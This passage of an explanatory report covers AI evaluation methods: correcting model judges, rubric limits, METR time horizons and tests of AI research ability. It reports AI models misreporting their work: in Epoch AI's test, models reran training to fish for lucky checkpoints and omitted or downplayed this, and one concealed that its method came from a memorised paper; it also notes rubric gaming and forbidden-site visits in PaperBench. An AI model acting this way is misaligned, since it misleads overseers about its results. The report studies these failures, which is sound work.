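For the judge that is right 85% of the time, a reported 22% becomes (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or 10%. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample that the judge has also graded. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 pieces of work graded by people were enough for a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, assuming the judge had graded a very large number. At an hour each, that would take 200 hours instead of GDPval's 2,000.

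### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *a* + *r* − 1, which is the rate at which the judge accepts good work minus the rate at which it accepts bad work. For the lenient judge in the table, this difference is only 0.21, so an error of 1 point in the reported score becomes an error of almost 5 points in the corrected one.

A judge may miss so much that its results can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling customer transactions. The judge found about a fifth of the kinds of defects that people found. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula can only give an estimate of zero or less when the reported rate is zero.

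The problem is harder when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In an invented example, System A has a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge is right 85% of the time on both its good and its bad work. System B has a true pass rate of 55% but writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 95% of its good work and 30% of its bad work. The judge's scores are 57% for A and about 66% for B. If the testers correct both scores with the error rates they measured on A, they get 60% for A and 72.5% for B, which widens the worse system's lead from about 9 points to 12.5.

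Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. On biology questions, one judge accepted Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones. For Gemma's answers, the gap was only 9 points. On math questions, the gaps were closer, at 52 and 40 points. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

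Testers can avoid this by having people grade a separate sample from each system, but human grading for every new model takes away some of the savings from using a judge. If testers only want to know which of two systems is better, the judge's ranking may be enough when the gap is large, but when the result is close, they need to know that the judge applies the same standard to both.

### Agreement and bias

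Testers often check an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but some of that agreement is due to chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a judge and a person each accept 90% of the work, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or just 0.17.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges using about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. Judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings, so testers shouldn't choose a judge based on a single ranking.

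Judges make some systematic mistakes, such as favoring long answers. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, even if a patient would struggle to find the important sentence in it. Artificial Analysis therefore reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length. Judges may also reward a polished style, so Artificial Analysis has them compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately in AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work.

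A judge may also prefer its own output or that of related models. This is hard to measure without comparing work of equal quality, because a strong model's own work may really be better. *Measurement Without Validity* cites two studies and concludes that such preferences are large enough to distort rankings of AI agents. Artificial Analysis, however, found minimal self-preference when it checked its panel of legal judges. The GDPval-AA ratings also show no obvious advantage for developers whose models serve as judges. OpenAI has a judge on the GDPval-AA panel but no model in the top fifteen, while Meta and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, hold second and third place without one. This is weak evidence, since those models might have ranked differently with other judges.

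Using judges from several companies can average out each judge's bias toward its own company's models, but not the mistakes they share. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study of toxicity ratings in 60 language varieties in which models agreed with one another more than with people. It also reports a comparison in which agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for a panel of three models and 0.57 for a single small model. The two humans' agreement with each other was 0.84.

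### Meeting the criteria without doing the job

A rubric and a judge let developers use reinforcement learning on work that no program can check. But the training also rewards bad work that the judge rates as good. The judges that Ahmed and colleagues tested would have rewarded more than three quarters of the incorrect feedback, so training with them would have done little to teach a model the difference between correct and incorrect feedback.

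Rubrics can miss false statements even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. In GDP.pdf, the judge sees the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document, so it can't catch a false statement that no criterion covers. The legal benchmark needed a separate check for hallucinations because a document could meet all the criteria and still contain invented facts. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned rubrics in the Remote Labor Index for a similar reason.

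These cases show that work can score high on a rubric without being good, but not how much further training on rubrics would widen the gap between score and quality. To find out, researchers could train a model on one set of rubrics and have experts who haven't seen those rubrics judge its work before and after training. If the rubric score rose much more than the experts' ratings, the model would mostly have learned to satisfy the criteria.

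PaperBench takes some precautions against this. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what to reproduce, and a monitor checks whether it visited forbidden websites, such as those hosting the authors' code. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for doing so. But hiding a rubric doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, and Starace and colleagues say their judge needs testing against submissions designed to fool it.

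### Do the errors multiply?

*Measurement Without Validity*, from August 2026, divides a test of an AI agent into three stages: generating the tasks, simulating the people the agent deals with, and judging the result. It gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1, and argues that the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the three. If the stages had validities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the whole test's validity would be at most 0.42.

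There is good evidence of problems in the first two stages. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Success rates on the retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which AI model played the customer. But the paper has no suitable measurement of the judging stage for any of the five benchmark configurations it examines, so it can't calculate any totals. Three of the four benchmarks use fixed programs as graders, and the paper treats reliability between graders as undefined for these because there is no second grader to compare.

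The validities of successive stages don't always multiply. They do if each is a correlation and each stage's errors are unrelated to those of the stage before. Suppose agents' results with simulated customers correlate at 0.8 with their results with real ones, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the simulated results. If the errors are unrelated, the judge's scores correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with the real results. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. It could be near 1 if the simulated customers were unusually difficult with some agents and the judge's scores corrected for this, or near 0.28 if the judge gave higher scores for the same artificial politeness that the simulated customers responded to.

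The product is therefore not always an upper limit, although the paper treats it as one even when the stages share biases. The paper does describe the rule as a conceptual model rather than a proved theorem. Another problem is that it estimates the stages with different kinds of quantities, such as a failure rate and a calibration error, and it isn't clear what multiplying these would measure.

The paper's survey is more useful than its formula. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. The author chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so this share isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 26 also include SWE-bench, which has no second grader and therefore no agreement to measure. But when a benchmark relies on a model judge, readers need some comparison between the judge's grades and people's to interpret the scores.

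### What a rubric can and can't open up

Three AI models also classified the 55 papers as a check on the survey. The models and the author agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (chance-corrected agreement of 0.83) but less well on whether the statistic suited the study (0.54). The models also had to quote evidence for their answers, and 8 to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

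This supports the case for rubrics, which replace some large judgements with small questions of fact. A judge is more likely to be consistent about whether the shop's memo includes the cost of refunds than about whether its advice is wise. Rubrics also make the standard public. A manager who thinks refunds are irrelevant can object to that criterion, and the builders can remove it and regrade every memo. She would have much less to object to if the judge gave only an overall preference for one memo.

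But someone still has to make the large judgement when writing the rubric. In PaperBench, the rubric writers already knew what a successful replication of each paper would produce. The agent was free to choose its method, so the task kept much of its difficulty. In the product decision, the goal itself is open, so a rubric could miss a better fourth option. Rubrics therefore work better when only the method is open than when the goal is open too.

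Test builders can add criteria as they discover what is missing, as Artificial Analysis did with hallucinations. That improvement came from experts who compared whole answers and explained their preferences. Model judges can greatly reduce how many answers experts have to grade, but experts still need to read some answers without a rubric to find out what the rubric leaves out.

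## Measuring long tasks by the time people need

A rubric score of 69% means little to someone who hasn't read the rubric, and a GDPval-AA rating of 1866 only shows how one AI model compares with others. METR wanted a unit that needs less explaining, and chose the time a skilled person takes to do the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human hours, at which it has a 50% success rate. The chart of these horizons is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misread the chart because the measurements behind it are complex.

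### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three programmers fix the tax bug in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, METR multiplies the three times and takes the cube root, which gives 40 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 47 minutes, because the slowest time affects it more. If a fourth programmer gives up after two hours, METR leaves that attempt out.

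An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every run. METR's staff look for reward hacking and for runs that may have failed only because the agent's budget was too small. After that, METR has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task, and it fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, raising *t* from one hour to two changes the right-hand side as much as raising it from ten hours to twenty.

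Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, we start by setting *p* to 0.8, which makes the left-hand side ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives 2.3, the number of times two hours must be halved. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes.

| Time people need | Model's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
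| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

METR also needs a rule for what counts as one task. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. In a long task, the later steps have to depend on the earlier ones, as when debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

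### What a horizon doesn't mean

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, published a list of limitations through METR. Kwa still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision or drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are the time a newcomer would need, rather than the time a regular programmer would need.

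An agent that succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks may do some of them reliably and consistently fail others. In one set of measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for the online shop than an even chance on every task, because an agent that has fixed one kind of fault will probably fix it again. But the owner still has to find out which kinds it can fix.

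She may also need much more than a 50% success rate. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. The formula gives the model in the example a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

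The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short tasks and long tasks separately. Getting better at very long tasks can therefore flatten a model's curve and shorten its 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

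In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* followed in January 2026 and measured the same models on a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Progress looked faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

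The new tasks were soon too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. So few were left that a handful of results could move the estimate by many hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

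METR's next update, in November, used a new collection with much longer tasks, up to about 200 hours of work for a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The update also covered research tasks that depend more on judgement and are harder to score.

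| Version | Long tasks | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14 of 170 take 8 hours or more | About 50 minutes | 7 months (since 2019) |
| January 2026 | 31 of 228 take 8 hours or more | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| November 2026 | The longest take about 200 hours | 27 hours | 3.6 months |

The doubling time of 3.6 months has an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Because growth compounds, that interval covers very different increases over a year. A horizon grows about 5.5-fold if it doubles every 4.9 months, 10-fold if every 3.6 months, and more than 50-fold if every 2.1 months.

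Even the slow end of the interval is fast compared with earlier expectations. In January, Kwa still stood by an extrapolation in which AI systems reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings. At 4.9 months per doubling, that is about 13 months, so models would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2027 if the trend continued.

Horizons from different versions of METR's tasks are hard to compare, though. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March called this forecast much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon in November is close to the original guess, but METR used harder tasks to measure it. The same models might have had much longer horizons on the old tasks, if those had still been hard enough to measure them.

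Kinniment and colleagues also found that models did worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take people the same time. Tasks of equal length can therefore differ in how hard they are for AI, and the curve treats that difference as noise.

### Timing people for weeks

Longer tasks would fix the saturation, but timing people on them is very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks. This would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting creating the tasks. Fifty 200-hour tasks would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and would cost more than $6 million at the same hourly rate.

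Timing people on long tasks is hard even with enough money. Few people can finish a 200-hour machine-learning project alone, and most of those who can would have to leave their jobs for five weeks. Some who tried would fail, and METR's method doesn't use the times of failed attempts. Timing people also delays the benchmark, and models may be able to solve most of it by the time it is ready.

As a result, METR obtained formal human baselines for only three of the new tasks in November. Baselines were already scarce in Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR had measured human times on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

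If METR's time estimates are all wrong by the same factor, the trend is unaffected. For example, if every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. The trend is wrong only if the factor varies with the length of the task. Suppose the longest horizon appears to grow from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR was right about the one-hour tasks but overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, the horizon actually grew from one hour to four, doubling every six months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such errors could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

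Very long tasks also differ more from real work of the same length, because most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project independently. Kwa thinks this question has no right answer, because METR's tasks don't involve any back-and-forth with a person.

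Failing to measure long tasks matters most to people who use benchmarks to show that an AI system can't yet do something. They can take some reassurance when a model fails most of the hard tasks, but none when it solves nearly all of them, because nobody knows how much further its abilities go. The METR researcher predicts in the post that if progress continues at the current rate, by the middle of 2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best AI systems.

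### Checking the trend and the horizons

METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from two people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating these times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

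Horizons also depend on whether failed human attempts are counted. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task would have taken that person longer than that. Including this information raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves failures out because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Both choices are defensible, so the difference between a horizon of 10 hours and one of 13 means little.

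ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that might change the doubling time. If stronger people did the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy ones could have, and METR would have underestimated how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, which would show who did which task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in its own use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. Correcting the faulty setting cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Having few tasks also makes the estimates less precise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks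 of that length.

The past trend is better supported than any forecast. Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. All four matched the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption with the 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend to fit the data but never go down.

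They also used item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how hard each question is by looking at which students get it right. In their version, each task has its own difficulty. The time people need for the task and the family of similar tasks it belongs to help predict this difficulty, but a five-minute task that every model fails can still count as very hard.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, as METR assumed, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

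Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mostly from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two versions gave nearly the same curves. The reanalysis therefore mainly changes the horizon estimates for models from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

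Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the pair's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may accurately track general ability on its tasks even in the range where it poorly reflects how long those tasks take people.

The flat stretch is also a reason for caution about longer tasks. Researchers found it only after they had results from many models on many tasks of that length, and there is no particular reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, horizons could jump across that range with little real improvement. If it becomes steep, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Either change would be hard to recognize because there are few tasks of that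 length and almost no measured human times.

### Where human time predicts little

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. Even horizons this short are meaningful as long as longer tasks are harder for the model.

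In some fields, that relationship is weak. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. One likely reason is that a person needs an hour to watch an hour of video, whether the question is about a character's motives or the color of a car. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and whether models succeeded. Kwa doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

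When the relationship between task length and success is weak, the formula still produces a horizon, but the number is almost arbitrary. Suppose a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 52% to 55%. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, its horizon rises from 1.1 hours to 1.3. With a slope of 0.05, where longer tasks are barely harder, the same improvement raises it from 3 hours to 16.

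This limits how much a time horizon can contribute to measuring general intelligence. The method works only where the things that slow people down also make AI systems fail, so it doesn't fit all kinds of work, even though all work can be measured in hours. METR's software tasks meet this condition well. For the shop's product decision, a manager might spend three weeks interviewing customers or reach the same conclusion in an afternoon, and it isn't clear that the three-week version would be harder for an AI system.

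### Are the steps equal?

Even where human time predicts success well, two doublings of the horizon may not be twice as much progress as one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Degrees Celsius are equal units, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Points on a test usually aren't equal in this way. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. Such scores can rank students or AI models without showing how far apart they are.

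The choice of scale affects whether AI progress looks steady or explosive. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same thing on different scales. On METR's own tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each rise of about 6 percentage points in its total score, so a steady rise in scores appears as exponential growth in hours.

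Measuring tasks by human time solves part of the problem. Time has a true zero and equal units, so a four-hour task takes people twice as long as a two-hour one. Using time also gives the score a meaning outside the benchmark, which the Capabilities Index lacks. But a four-hour task doesn't necessarily require twice the ability.

Lewis suspects that doubling the time horizon requires much less than twice the ability, because the time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics might answer an exam question in an hour, while an educated amateur would need weeks with the textbooks. Most people wouldn't say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics, even though the amateur takes hundreds of times as long. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since differences in ability tend to multiply the time needed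 instead of adding a fixed amount. If Lewis is right, steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

Treating hours as units of ability also has strange consequences. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By that measure, the 426-minute gain from a single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that these estimates are imprecise and that the step is smaller on the 80% horizon. But any quantity that keeps doubling gives this result, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

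METR can fairly reply that it measures the length of tasks. The claim that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months doesn't depend on any theory of ability, and it is useful to an employer who pays for work by the hour. Lewis's argument counts against the different claim that the systems become twice as capable each time. It also weakens claims that AI progress in general is speeding up or slowing down, because changing the scale can turn a speedup into a slowdown, or the reverse.

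Lewis suggests that the mix of tasks may partly explain one such change, the faster growth in horizons since 2024. METR's original collection combined a set of very short tasks with the longer ones in HCAST, which seem to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady improvement would then look faster once models had moved on to the longer tasks. Consistent with this explanation, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

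Thermometers once had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol each expand a little unevenly as they warm, but in different ways, so thermometers made with them disagreed. Scientists had to work for a long time on both instruments and theory to settle what a degree should be. Lewis thinks AI measurement might improve in the same way, but that getting started will be harder. Scientists could check any thermometer against freezing and boiling water, while AI researchers have few such fixed points because they keep replacing their tasks as models learn to solve them.

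## Testing whether AI can do research

Time horizons suit tasks whose goal is set in advance, but researchers have to find the goal themselves. They have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach has failed. Feedback is slow, because an experiment can run for days and other researchers may need years to find out whether the result matters. A test that supplies the question and a number to improve is easy to score, but it leaves out much of the work of research.

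Many of these tests concern research on AI itself, since forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on AI systems taking over that research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes how AI companies divide the work between people and AI agents. Agents write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents have beaten human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. It is less clear how well they would set priorities and make those judgements.

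### Rediscovering a known method

Epoch AI tried to test invention with a numerical score in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The task was to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The method to match was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

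A model's result is its share of the improvement that SDPO made over a strong earlier method, the baseline:

share of the human gain = (model's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. With invented numbers, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5. A generous assessment gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and its lead shrank when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

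The models described their results more favorably. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by luck. If such a method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average run. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch AI's staff therefore had to read the records to find out which gains were real, even though the test had a numerical score.

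SDPO is also a demanding standard, because researchers try many ideas that fail and mostly publish the ones that work. Epoch AI compared the models with a published success, not with researchers given the same 3,000 hours and instructions. Even a good researcher might have found nothing under those conditions. The 15% is good evidence that Sol couldn't match a recent human success on demand, but weaker evidence that it is worse at this kind of research than a typical researcher.

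GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two newer models, came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the code it had received for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention SDPO when it described its method. Because Astra only had to remember an idea that Sol would have had to find, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of whether models are getting better at inventing.

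Any method worth rediscovering will have this problem, because the paper that describes it soon becomes training data. Epoch AI could choose a new paper for each generation of models, but then a higher score might only mean that the new paper was easier to match.

The spoiled runs were still informative, because the models that knew about SDPO didn't match its results either. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. A researcher who knew the method had worked for someone else would have had good reason to suspect an implementation mistake and keep looking for it.

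### Asking the original authors

A program can compare post-training methods by their scores, but many research questions have no such scores, so people have to judge the answers. Conference reviewers are the obvious choice because they already judge research papers. In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, went through blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

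Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider the acceptance of AI-written papers by peer reviewers weak evidence that AI can do research. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

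Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about how to control the "personas", or characters, that a language model can take on. The second was about how to detect when new data differ too much from the old, for models that make predictions from tables of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, extra credits for experiments, and full internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

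David Africa, who co-wrote the original personas paper, called the agent's experiments and choice of methods "bizarre". The agent had hand-picked which personality traits to study, without a good reason. In the other project, the agent designed six statistics based on the model's inner workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents for a more readable version. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

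The run records show where the projects went wrong. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after about five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't have settled the question. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

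Each agent could send its draft to another AI model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The referee raised many of the same objections as the human authors, including the hand-picked traits, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had reviewed their early drafts favorably.

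Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate as the AI referees. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI models can already recognize bad research and only need to learn to act on it. If they can, developers could use AI referees to train better researchers.

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When a new result seemed to overturn one agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

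Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, as the models in Epoch AI's test had. If anything, the agents were too quick to drop their more exciting claims. The difference may be that Epoch AI's models had to raise a number, while these agents could finish with an honest negative result. The models and software also differed, so this is only a guess.

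The drawback of using the authors as reviewers is that they knew an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts can disagree with them. They also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Judging test designs and arguments

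A single research project takes days, so another approach is to test smaller pieces of research judgement. METR did this in its November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.). In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-made designs useful. It also reports that METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run.

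Counting only the useful designs would have hidden the improvement. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the same problem with research ideas in general. If each generation of models produces better ideas that still fall short of what a researcher would accept, the researcher rejects them all and sees no progress. Suppose METR's staff wanted at least 7 points out of 10, and successive models earned 2, 4 and 6. The number of useful designs would be zero each time, and the next model might seem to have acquired the ability suddenly.

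In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since METR (2026) lists it among the five tasks in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. The paper starts from the observation that philosophers rarely settle large questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, but can often agree on whether a particular objection is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity, and gave it an overall rating.

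One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which makes her belief true. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, wrongly accepted the objection and rated its strength at 0.9.

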